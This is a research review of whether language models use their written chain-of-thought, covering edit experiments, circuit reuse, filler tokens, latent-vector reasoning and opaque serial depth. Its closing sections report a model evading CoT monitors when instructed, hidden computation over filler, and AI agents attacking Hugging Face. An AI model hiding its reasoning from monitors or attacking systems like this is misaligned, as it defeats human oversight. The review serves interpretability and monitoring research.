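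The comparison between MMLU subjects is cleaner, because all the questions have four options and received the same kinds of edit. Gemma's rate of wrong answers after an edit was 7.5% in high-school psychology, where it had been right 93% of the time, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it had been right 36% of the time. A wrong answer still doesn't prove that the model followed the edit, because any disturbance might cause a mistake on a question it can only just solve. Continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more words from the altered step than those in which the model ignored it, which supports the paper's reading, but the overlap was small outside GSM8K. Rewording the same step without changing its meaning would be a stronger control.

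Human annotators also found fewer wrong answers than the automatic labels did. In a random sample, they put the rate of wrong answers on BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, compared with 44% from the paper's labels. Their rates for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the trend remained but was less steep.

The paper attributes the DeepSeek model's low rates to its training in reasoning, which may have taught it to check its work. A simpler explanation may be that the model copied the answer from its original long reasoning. The researchers altered the numbered steps that the model writes after this reasoning, and the original reasoning may still have been in the prompt. If it was, the result is weak evidence about whether the model needs the long reasoning to reach its answer.

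### Edits that change the mechanism

Kang and colleagues at Brown University argue that editing a model's written steps can change how it computes its answer. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, sums of two three-digit numbers and put its written working into a standard form. For 111 + 435, the working is 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. They then changed one number, for example by writing 611 + 30 after 111 + 400 = 511. The model has used the altered number if it continues with 641, but not if it continues with 541.

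The model used the altered number 39.3% of the time, averaged over five kinds of step. Even when it only had to copy the final sum from the previous step, it wrote the altered number about half the time and the original sum the other half. Kang and colleagues conclude that in at least half of these cases the model had already determined its answer independently of the chain of thought.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the edits leave other parts of the working intact. In the example, 511 still appears just before the altered 611, and a model could recover the final sum from 541 + 5. A model that ignores one altered number may still be using the written steps around it.

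The researchers also let the model continue freely after the error and read 60 of these continuations. The model pointed out and corrected the error in 73.3% of them and followed it to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In another 13.3%, it kept reasoning with the error but still gave the correct sum. In the remaining 10%, it added a step that cancelled the error. For example, after an edit changed the start of 252 + 175 to 252 + 500, the model continued with "− 325".

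In their most informative experiment, the researchers controlled which tokens the network attended to. They recorded the attention weights on 20 other, unedited sums and imposed them on the edited runs at the step that adds the tens.

| Attention weights | Model used the altered number (%) |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1 |
| Copied from unedited runs | 73.3 |
| Copied from edited runs | 14.7 |

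With its ordinary attention pattern, the network mostly used whatever number was in the text. The edit apparently shifted its attention elsewhere. In ordinary runs, then, the network probably does read the number from the step, although the 21.1% alone would suggest that the step rarely matters. Kang and colleagues also replaced internal vectors at the edited number one layer at a time. Replacements in layers 5 to 19 mostly led to the altered sum, while earlier or later ones mostly left the original. The researchers suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency in time for later layers to avoid the altered number.

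The experiment covers one simple task, and the effect was smaller at most other steps. It still weakens the evidence that models don't use their written steps on easy tasks. When Gemma ignored an altered number in its working on a school maths problem, it may have detected the error and gone back to the figures in the question. It might have used the original step if the researchers hadn't changed it. A changed answer is therefore stronger evidence that a model uses a step than an unchanged answer is that it doesn't, though Kang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an intervention can also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

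### Partial products, letters and bridge entities

Of the three tasks, multiplication has the most direct evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) replaced intermediate values in written multiplications with random ones and found that these values causally affect the final output. Removing the tokens that don't hold results did not lower performance. The answer therefore depends on the partial products, but the words around them don't seem to help, even as extra tokens. The paper calls the values "partially mutable", so changing one evidently doesn't always change the answer.

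If an experimenter changes the partial product 23,082 to 23,182 in the working for 3847 × 2916, a model that adds up the written partial products will answer 11,217,952 instead of 11,217,852. The strongest recent models would often avoid this error. That is a plausible inference from the fact that several of them can multiply four-digit numbers without any written steps. The same edit should cause more errors with longer numbers, for which they still depend on the text.

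The closest measurement for letter counting comes from a BIG-Bench Hard task on counting objects. Changing numbers in the written steps led Gemma to a wrong answer 16.2% of the time, and changing words did so 24.2% of the time. But that task involves no spelling, and the question still lists the objects. In "strawberry", the letters are hidden inside tokens, so a model has less to check a written letter against.

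The experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives indirect evidence that the written letters affect the answer. Writing out steps lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on longer strings with merged letters, which should not have happened if the steps had no effect on the answer. It therefore seems likely that changing the last written r in "strawberry" to a t, before the model updates its count, would often change the answer from three to two. The edit might fail with such a famous word, because many models have probably memorised its count.

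For two-hop recall, the corresponding edit replaces the bridge entity. If the text is changed to say that Elvis Presley performed *Imagine* and the model then answers "Priscilla Presley", its answer depends on the written name. In the closest measured case, negating a factual claim in Gemma's reasoning on MMLU led to a wrong answer only 8.5% of the time. That is weak evidence about bridge entities, because denying a fact doesn't give the model another name to look up.

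The effect should probably be much larger for the invented facts used by Balesni and colleagues. Their models couldn't name Showing as the city where Russ's spouse was born without first writing the spouse's name, "Hay". If "Hay" is replaced with another invented spouse, the models should give that person's birthplace instead, unless they notice the error and correct it. The *Imagine* question is likely to be less sensitive to such a change, because a model may associate the song directly with Yoko Ono and give her name even when the written step names the wrong performer.

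## Whether single-pass mechanisms reappear inside written reasoning

Editing a chain of thought can show that the answer to the *Imagine* question depends on the written "John Lennon", but it can't show which parts of the network then retrieve "Yoko Ono". If the same parts answer a direct question about Lennon's wife, studies of direct answers also explain this step of written reasoning.

### Two versions of the claim

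When a model writes out its reasoning, it may carry out the steps with the same attention heads, MLPs or internal directions that it uses in the no-CoT condition (*reuse*). Understanding a mechanism found in the no-CoT condition may also help researchers predict which written steps will be wrong (*prediction*).

Neither version implies the other. A model could reuse its addition components in every written sum but make most of its mistakes by choosing the wrong numbers to add. Conversely, direct answers and written steps could use mechanisms that share no components but are both weak at sums with many carries, so errors in direct answers would predict errors in written steps.

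To test reuse, a researcher can switch off the components that produce direct answers to small sums and see whether the model still gets the same sums right inside a chain of thought. If it does, that is evidence against reuse, but not conclusive evidence. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, point out that other components may take over the work of one that is switched off. Refuting reuse would also require showing that the original components contribute nothing to the written step when they are left on. The prediction version of the reuse claim fails if an error detector trained on direct answers does no better on written steps than guessing, or than a simple rule such as counting carries.

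Both tests should use the same small calculation, done once alone and once inside a chain. Answering 3847 × 2916 directly and writing the step 3847 × 6 = 23,082 are different calculations, so a difference between the components behind them would be weak evidence about whether the model reuses components.

### Attention heads in both conditions

Dutta and colleagues examined how Llama-2 7B solves puzzles about invented creatures. In one, it has to decide whether Max is bright, given that he is a lempus, that every lempus is a tumpus and that every tumpus is bright. They divided the model's written solution into ten subtasks. In each one, the model decides what to write next, copies a statement or draws an inference. The sets of attention heads used for different kinds of subtask overlapped considerably instead of forming separate circuits.

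Heads in the first half of the network moved information between related creatures, and heads from the 16th layer onwards wrote the answer. Several heads wrote the same answer at once, taking it from different places: the solved examples in the prompt, the question and the steps written so far. The model relied on its written steps more in some subtasks than in others. Because the model wrote steps throughout, these results show reuse from one written step to another but not between written and direct answers.

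*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) compared how Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, answered 32 short maths word problems with and without written steps. The prompt contained one solved example, which showed either the steps or only the answer. The researchers took the output of an attention head at a token of the written reasoning and inserted it into the direct-answer run, just after the words "The answer is". Moving one head's output at a time had little effect, but moving the outputs of many heads together made the model's probabilities more like those of the run with written steps. Outputs from a different problem also had some effect, but random numbers did not.

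The researchers then set the outputs of selected heads to zero and tested the model on word problems with and without written steps, and on bare equations such as "14 + 312 =". The table shows the results for one of their two ways of selecting heads, with their percentages converted into correct answers out of 32.

| Heads switched off | Bare equation | Word problem, immediate answer | Word problem, written steps |
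|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Selected by moving outputs from written reasoning | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Selected by inserting random numbers | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Chosen at random | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The heads selected from written reasoning also mattered for bare equations, as the reuse version predicts. But heads that merely responded strongly to random numbers were almost as important, so both sets may consist of heads that the network needs for nearly everything. Without the selected heads, the model also lost track of the phrase "The answer is" and confused the solved example with the question. Dura and colleagues therefore describe the heads as supporting reasoning in several overlapping ways and do not claim to have isolated a circuit for calculation. Length may also partly explain the drop to zero with written steps, since the heads were off for every token of the solution and each token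 was another chance for an error.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares the two modes of Qwen3-8B, a model whose users can turn thinking on or off. With thinking off, the model activated many more attention heads, and disabling some of them improved its accuracy on several benchmarks. Direct answers therefore seem to involve heads that written reasoning doesn't need and that sometimes reduce accuracy. Researchers could learn nothing about the written steps from a failure in those heads. However, the comparison used whole problems, so the two modes differed in what the network had to compute as well as how.

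In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same internal components to add numbers in very different kinds of text. This makes it more plausible that the model also uses them for sums inside a chain of thought. But the researchers traced individual predictions, not the steps of a long solution.

### Moving vectors into a direct answer

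Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, tried to transfer the benefit of written reasoning to a direct answer. They trained sparse autoencoders to break the internal vectors of Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B into components as the models read maths word problems. One prompt contained only the problem, and the other began with three examples solved step by step. The researchers then took the 20 components that differed most between the two runs and copied their values from the second run into the first. This usually made the correct answer more probable in Pythia-2.8B, but in Pythia-70M the effect varied widely and was often negative.

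The experiment is weaker evidence about written reasoning than its design suggests. The researchers took the vectors from layer 2 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any steps, so the components reflect what the model had read. Unlike the other prompt, the solved examples also showed the model what an answer looks like, so a better grasp of the format could explain the gain. Components chosen at random often worked better than the 20 that differed most. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread widely, but this result would also fit a general effect of the examples.

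*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* apparently cites this study for the difference between the components active with chain-of-thought prompts and those active with direct answers. The difference is weak evidence against reuse, because Chen and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, and separately trained autoencoders can break similar vectors into different components.

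They also found that fewer neurons were active with the chain-of-thought prompt, but this does not hold for written reasoning in general either. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that chain-of-thought prompting reduced the number of active neurons on tasks with open-ended answers but increased it on tasks with fixed options.

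*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* describes a similar experiment with vectors from the written steps. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve 1,319 school maths problems in writing. They took the vector at one token and one layer of the solution, inserted it at the end of a prompt that asked for only the answer, and let the model continue. Llama normally got 8.7% of the problems right when it answered directly and 84.6% with written steps. The paper reports that 99.5% were recoverable by inserting vectors this way.

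That last figure counts a problem as recovered if any patch led to the right answer. The researchers patched every token at about half of the layers, so a 200-token solution in Llama received around 3,200 patches. On average, patches succeeded about 20% to 30% of the time, depending on the layer.

What Llama wrote after a patch is more informative.

| Llama's output after the patch | Correct (%) |
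|---|---|
| Complete written solution | 62.5 |
| Mostly equations | 51.8 |
| One shortened step | 36.6 |
| Answer only | 10.8 |

When the patched Llama gave only an answer, it did barely better than the 8.7% it scored without a patch. Most of the gain came from patches that made it write steps despite the instruction not to. Vectors from verbs such as "eats" succeeded about three times as often as vectors from the numbers in a calculation. When the model could write a long reply, the best single location in the first quarter of the solution recovered 80% of the problems, close to its ordinary accuracy with written steps.

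The patches therefore seem to transfer mainly a tendency to write a solution, perhaps with part of a plan, and the model then solves the problem again. This explanation also fits the fact that patched runs solved problems the original chain of thought got wrong. Disturbance alone can't account for the effect, because random vectors of the same size succeeded in only 20.7% of the cases where the real patches did. But this explanation doesn't establish whether the network uses the same components to calculate in both conditions.

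### Predicting errors in written sums

The best evidence for the prediction version comes from addition. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers, such as 327 + 471, and examined its vector at the equals sign. Gemma writes one digit per token, so they focused on the first digit of the answer, where it made most of its errors.

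One of their probes reads the digit from an angle, like the hand of a clock with ten hours. It multiplies the vector x by two learned vectors, w₁ and w₂, to get a point in a plane, and then calculates

θ = atan2(w₁·x, w₂·x)

digit = 10θ / 2π

Here θ is the direction of the point from the centre. Such a circle resembles the slowest wave in the digit code of the two-layer multiplication network. In the last layers, this probe correctly identified the digit the model would write next about 92% of the time. A second probe of the same kind, trained on the correct digit instead, did about equally well, even though the model answered half of the examples wrong. If the two probes disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Most detectors built on this idea predicted errors with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

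The second probe might have learned to add the numbers itself. Sun and colleagues checked this in layer 5, where probes could already read both numbers almost perfectly but none could yet find the sum. They conclude that the probes do not simply do the arithmetic themselves, but they do not claim that the network holds a clean copy of the correct answer. It may contain only partial information that the probe refines.

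They then applied detectors trained on standalone sums to word-problem solutions in which the model wrote each step as a + b = c. The detectors still predicted whether a step was correct with more than 80% accuracy. When the model retried the steps that the detectors flagged, it corrected up to 11% of its wrong steps without spoiling any correct ones.

This result supports the prediction version for small sums and makes reuse more likely, because the same probe works in both settings only if the vectors are similar enough. It does not show that the same heads produced them. The written steps also looked almost exactly like the training sums, including the equals sign, which made the test easier than one with sums in ordinary prose. The detectors can find only calculation errors, so they would miss a case where the model correctly adds two numbers that it should have subtracted.

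### How far ahead a pass plans

Single-pass findings would also matter if a network worked out the whole answer before writing its steps, because the steps would then repeat the result of an earlier pass, and studying that pass could explain the answer. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested whether models do this on 12 tasks. They trained a small network to use the internal vector at each token of a chain of thought to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the length of the chain. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model that they had trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning.

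The parity task closely resembles letter counting. The model must decide whether one particular digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a string of digits. In its chain of thought, it goes through the digits and keeps count. A probe trained on Qwen3-32B's vectors could not usefully predict the answer until the model had processed the last digit. The probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last digit, no better than guessing, and 0.94 after the last.

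All the digits were in the prompt from the start, so the network could have counted them in parallel. Apparently it did not, or it stored the result in a form that the probe couldn't read. This suggests that a written count depends on many small operations rather than a hidden total computed in an earlier pass. A circuit that fails to count everything at once may therefore go unused when the model counts in writing. Circuits for finding the next item or adding one should still matter.

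The result was different for easier, multiple-choice questions about common sense and academic knowledge, where the probe often detected the answer within the first few tokens of the chain. But these early predictions were less accurate than the model's own direct answers, and Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression rather than a plan. Predictions of later tokens also became less accurate with distance, except on tasks such as parity, where the text follows a regular pattern.

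The researchers still put the early signals to use by letting Qwen3-32B skip its chain of thought whenever the probe was confident of an answer within the first five tokens. The model skipped it on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and 12.4% of the MMLU questions, but on none of the parity questions. Average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. A few early passes can help predict whether a model needs to write steps, although this result doesn't show which step would go wrong.

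### What a no-CoT test leaves out

Some parts of written reasoning have no counterpart in a direct answer. A model that must immediately give the product of two numbers never has to choose between multiplying digit by digit and rounding one factor first, so a complete account of direct multiplication would not explain how a model makes such choices in written reasoning. In the resampling experiments, sentences that set out a plan or returned to an earlier step had the most influence on the final answer.

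A model also can't notice an error in a no-CoT test, because there is no earlier step to check. The experiment by Kang and colleagues with altered sums suggests that error detection still happens inside forward passes, so researchers can study it by applying the usual tools to passes from the middle of a chain. But they would still need to explain why the model reconsiders its method at one point and later returns to the original plan. These choices may depend on hundreds of earlier tokens.

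Results from Xu and colleagues may help researchers choose which forward passes to study. They compared ways of using Qwen3-32B's uncertainty to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, with chains that averaged more than 7,000 tokens. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, averaging the probabilities of all tokens scored 0.72, while using only the 100 least probable tokens scored 0.78. The passes that produced those 100 tokens may be good candidates, though nobody has shown that the errors begin there.

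Long runs add another difficulty. If every step succeeds with probability p and a model never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate s is

H = ln s / ln p.

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to about 693 steps. A single-pass study that explained the remaining 1% of errors could therefore matter a great deal for long solutions.

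Sinha and colleagues found that p doesn't stay the same, although the formula assumes it does. They gave models one word per turn and asked them to add its number from the dictionary to a running total without writing steps. Qwen3-32B was always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were almost perfect on that turn when the history was correct, got worse when it contained errors.

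Testing a single sum in a clean prompt would miss this effect, which occurs only when the text contains earlier mistakes. A researcher could put such mistakes in the prompt and examine the next forward pass, but the study would then be about how the network responds to earlier text as well as how it adds.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained the models to reach a correct result instead of continuing the pattern of the text. Another possible reason is that the conversation kept the models' earlier answers but not their reasoning, so the models reasoned afresh on each turn. The result is encouraging for long conversations, but it doesn't show that a reasoning model is unaffected by earlier mistakes in its current chain of thought, because those mistakes remain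 in the context and later steps may use them.

### A letter count, pass by pass

Suppose a model counts the r's in "strawberry" by writing "s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1, w 1, b 1, e 1, r 2, r 3, y 3. The answer is 3." The forward passes that produce these tokens perform quite different operations. The table matches some of these operations with the most relevant findings.

| What the model writes | What the pass has to do | Relevant finding |
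|---|---|---|
| "s" | Choose to spell the word and retrieve its first letter | Probes find first letters in the vectors at a word's tokens |
| "0" after "s" | Compare the letter with r and start the count | None from letter-counting studies |
| "a" | Recognise that "str" is complete and move on to "aw" | None from letter-counting studies |
| "2" | Recognise another r and add one to the last number | Shared components for addition; late layers that may favour "1" |
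| "r" for the third time | Keep its place within the double letter | Token vectors contain some spelling information |
| "The" after "y 3" | Recognise the end of the word and stop counting | Probes find last letters |
| Final "3" | Copy the last count | Induction heads copy from earlier text |

The single-pass findings mostly concern retrieving information, such as a letter or a sum, and much less how a model keeps its place in the word or determines when to stop. Dura and colleagues mention earlier research on *iteration heads*, attention heads that support step-by-step generation, which might perform some of these functions. But that research began with written steps, so it doesn't show that a study of direct answers would have found the same heads.

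Several of the models that Datta and colleagues tested answered "1" to almost every letter-counting question. If their last layers suppress other counts in favour of "1" whenever a model writes a count, the running count in written reasoning should often get stuck there, and the model would write "r 1" again at the second r. If it correctly writes "r 2", the bias toward "1" must depend on the form of the direct question. Researchers could examine the same late MLPs and attention heads during direct answers and written counting.

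None of the studies discussed here has followed the same circuit through both conditions on letter counting, multi-digit multiplication or two-hop recall. Two-hop recall would probably be the easiest place to start. Researchers could find the heads and MLPs that a model needs to complete "John Lennon's wife was", then switch them off as it writes the last step of its answer to the *Imagine* question. As a control, they would also have to separately switch off an equally large set of components that matter for other facts, since the results from the very small Qwen model show how easily any important set can look like part of the reasoning. If only the first intervention stops the model from writing "Yoko Ono", the model is using the same components to recall her name in both conditions.

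## Whether reasoning will stay in written text

If models carry out their intermediate steps in internal vectors, experimenters will have no written step, such as "John Lennon", to delete, replace or resample. They could still use probes, the logit lens and activation patching, because the models would still run forward passes. The dispute over what to study therefore depends partly on where future models will do their reasoning. Reasoning could move out of written text if ordinary models did more in one pass or used extra positions filled with meaningless tokens, or if developers trained models to pass vectors from step to step in place of words.

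### How much computation fits between written tokens

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a way to compare these routes. A model's *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of simple operations it can carry out without passing through something a person can read. Adding two numbers counts as one operation, and adding 1,000 numbers counts as ten, because a circuit can add them in pairs. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the paper gives an upper limit of

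11,322 + 20 log₂ T

operations, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Filler changes only T. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds 20 operations to a limit of about 11,500, and even those 20 only sum longer lists in attention. Better training leaves the limit where it is but may let the model use more of it. Passing vectors multiplies the limit by the number of steps, so a hundred steps would raise it above a million.

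These limits are a poor guide to how much useful reasoning a model does. They also depend on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume for this calculation that nobody can read the vectors, but they note that the logit lens might make the vectors readable.

### More work in a single pass

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt measured how well a range of models perform without written steps. The first test used 907 mostly easy competition maths problems, ten solved examples and an instruction to reply with only a number. Greenblatt assembled this new set because Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of some better-known problems right without written steps, regardless of difficulty, which suggests memorisation. A second test used generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven nested operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers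 without filler.

| Model | Competition problems | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1 | 53.2 |

Each company's newer models are better than its older ones at answering immediately, but the rate of improvement varies a lot. GPT-5.1 barely improved on GPT-4o, although it is much stronger when it can reason in writing. Better written reasoning evidently doesn't by itself lead to better immediate answers.

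Some of the problems would take a person several steps, such as counting the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Opus 4.5 gave the right answer, 105, when the prompt repeated the question five times. With repetition, it solved about half of the problems that would take a good high-school competitor an estimated three to four minutes. Opus 4.5 made those time estimates itself, so they are rough. Greenblatt suspects that most of the problems were in the training data, though probably without the answers beside them. When Opus 4.5 could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 90.6% of the set, twice its score without written steps.

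Baherwani and colleagues later tested similar arithmetic and seem to have found a sudden jump, from 23.2% for GPT-5.2 to 99.8% for GPT-5.5. As in their multiplication test, both scores may be too high because the researchers discarded replies that contained reasoning. For example, Opus 4.5 scored 67.4% in a set-up where it reasoned in 61% of its replies, but 57.0% when prefilling had almost eliminated the reasoning. A bias of about 10 points can't explain the whole jump, but a larger one could if GPT-5.5 reasoned in most of its replies.

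### Computing over filler

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises the early experiments, which gave little reason to expect filler text to help. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with rows of periods and found no benefit. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small transformers could learn to use filler on toy problems, but only after training on chains of thought whose steps could run in parallel.

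Greenblatt found that newer models benefit without any such training. Counting from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots, meaningless Latin text, and repeating the problem worked about as well.

A commenter objected that the gain might come from the prompt, which included the claim that the filler would give the model "extra space to process the problem". The model might have taken this as a sign that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt then varied the wording.

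| Prompt given to Opus 4.5 | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2 |
| Filler described as extra space | 51.1 |
| Filler described as a distraction | 51.1 |
| Filler without any description | 50.4 |
| Filler promised but left out | 45.8 |

For Opus 4.5, this answers the objection about wording, but the filler itself could still act as a cue, as it clearly does in some models. When Baherwani and colleagues used lists of animals or fruits as filler, Qwen3.5-397B fell from 90.6% to almost zero on four-digit multiplication, because it abandoned the short answer format and wrote long outputs. For Opus 4.5, however, repeating the word "pause" after the question raised multiplication accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 when the repeated word came before the question. One would expect this difference if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question.

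Smaller models may benefit from filler for other reasons. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models. Greenblatt, however, found no clear gain in weak models such as Claude Haiku 3. The studies used different tasks, so their results don't strictly conflict, but they make a single explanation less likely.

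The best evidence that models compute over filler comes from their internal activations. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and put dots before the answer. In DeepSeek V3, the logit lens showed the first number (74) mostly at the early dots and the second (6) at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

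They then tested whether the model used this information. They took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, and moved the keys and values stored at 100 dots from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. This is activation patching, and editing the text could not replace it here because the dots look the same in both runs.

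Brauer and colleagues also compared filler with written reasoning on systems of equations, where filler had raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as in an immediate answer, but spread over many positions. In a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The comparison is visual and covers one task, but it suggests findings about single forward passes should transfer better to filler than to written reasoning.

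An auditor wouldn't normally know which values to look for, so the researchers gave another language model the tokens that the logit lens ranked highest across the filler, without the question or the answer. This second model identified the hidden values in 82% to 94% of cases. But all of these values were numbers or names, and nobody had trained the models to hide them. An intention to deceive, for example, may not correspond to any single token.

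Filler seems unlikely to replace written reasoning on hard problems. It adds almost no serial depth, and it improved Opus 4.5's score by only six points, compared with 45 from written reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect in Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning and with fine-tuning, but neither produced a lasting benefit. However, models can produce filler themselves. When told not to reason in words, the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 did so in 71% of attempts, and its accuracy on those attempts rose from 28.7% to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

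### Passing vectors in place of words

Coconut, a method from 2024, feeds the final vector from one forward pass into the first layer as the next input, instead of choosing a token. The model repeats this for a number of steps and then returns to ordinary tokens for its answer. A result from the last layer can therefore reach the first layer without being reduced to the roughly 17 bits that a token carries.

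This also removes the random choice at each step, so a prompt leads to only one chain of vectors. Resampling a step would give the same vector, but gradient-based methods could work across steps again. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) instead trains models to reason in a short series of special tokens that aren't words and that a reader can't understand.

CODI, a related method, trains one model to reason both in words and in vectors. In word mode, the model learns to write steps produced by a stronger model. In vector mode, it has to reach the answer after six vectors. Training also pushes the model's internal activations at the start of the answer to be similar in both modes, so that the vector mode learns from the written steps.

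In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues trained a CODI model with one billion parameters. To check that the vectors helped, they also gave the model a mode for answering immediately, using the same weights. It solved 36.7% of GSM8K's school maths problems when answering immediately, 41.6% with vectors and 42.1% with written steps. The vectors therefore helped about as much as written steps, but neither helped this small model much.

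The researchers then examined problems with two intermediate results. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and each member then recruits 2 more. The intermediate results are 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 × 2 = 16, and the answer is 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. Most of the other tokens it produced had low probabilities and were hard to interpret. As with the sums over filler, the intermediate results were often present even when the answer was wrong.

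Patching confirmed that the model used them. Replacing the third or fifth vector with an average from other problems left accuracy unchanged if those problems had the same intermediate result, and lowered it if they had a different one. Replacing the fifth vector with an average from problems with a different result also made the model give the answer that fitted the new number much more often than a random replacement did, though still not most of the time. The prompt still contained the original numbers, from which the model can partly work out the original answer.

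To rule out that alternative, the researchers averaged the prompt's internal vectors over 50 versions with different numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the reasoning vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results worked as well as the originals, so these vectors seem to contribute mainly the two intermediate results.

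Cywinski and colleagues doubt that larger models would be this easy to read. CODI learns to reason in words at the same time, which may lead it to store the intermediate results it would write. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone, without written examples, might develop representations that the logit lens can't translate. The templates also had a fixed structure with exactly two intermediate results, so the researchers knew what to look for. The steps in a messier problem may not be clear. Still, a method designed for single passes recovered the steps here, where methods that edit sentences couldn't have been used because the reasoning wasn't written out.

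### What deployed models do

Among deployed models, GPT-6 Astra raises the most doubt about whether reasoning stays in written text. Fortune (2026) covered reports that it uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the original report "confused", but according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026) he gave no details and did not deny that OpenAI had used more depth. If the reports are right, Astra can do more computation between written tokens, but the hidden computation still stops at each token. Four loops would multiply the opaque serial depth by about four, however long the chain of thought, whereas in a model that passes vectors between steps, that depth can keep growing. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried mainly that other companies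 would copy the technique and take it further.

OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reported that Astra could evade monitors that read its chain of thought, based largely on tests that instructed it to do so. OpenAI also said that the model can't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). That fits the view that hard problems still require written steps.

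Other evidence also suggests that models still reason in text. Greenblatt led Redwood Research's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and, as Infobae reports, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compared the written reasoning of Astra and three other frontier models on maths problems. The total length of the reasoning varied much more between models than the length of each step, and Astra's steps were about as long as those of OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus. The amount of text doesn't show whether a model that writes fewer steps is doing some of them internally or just leaving out unnecessary checks.

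Deployed frontier models therefore probably still do most of their hard reasoning in text, although they need it for fewer easy problems than before. None of these reports describes a deployed model that passes vectors between steps as Coconut does. Outsiders can't verify this for closed models, because companies don't have to publish their architectures. Redwood Research has proposed that companies disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, and has developed a version of opaque serial depth for these disclosures.
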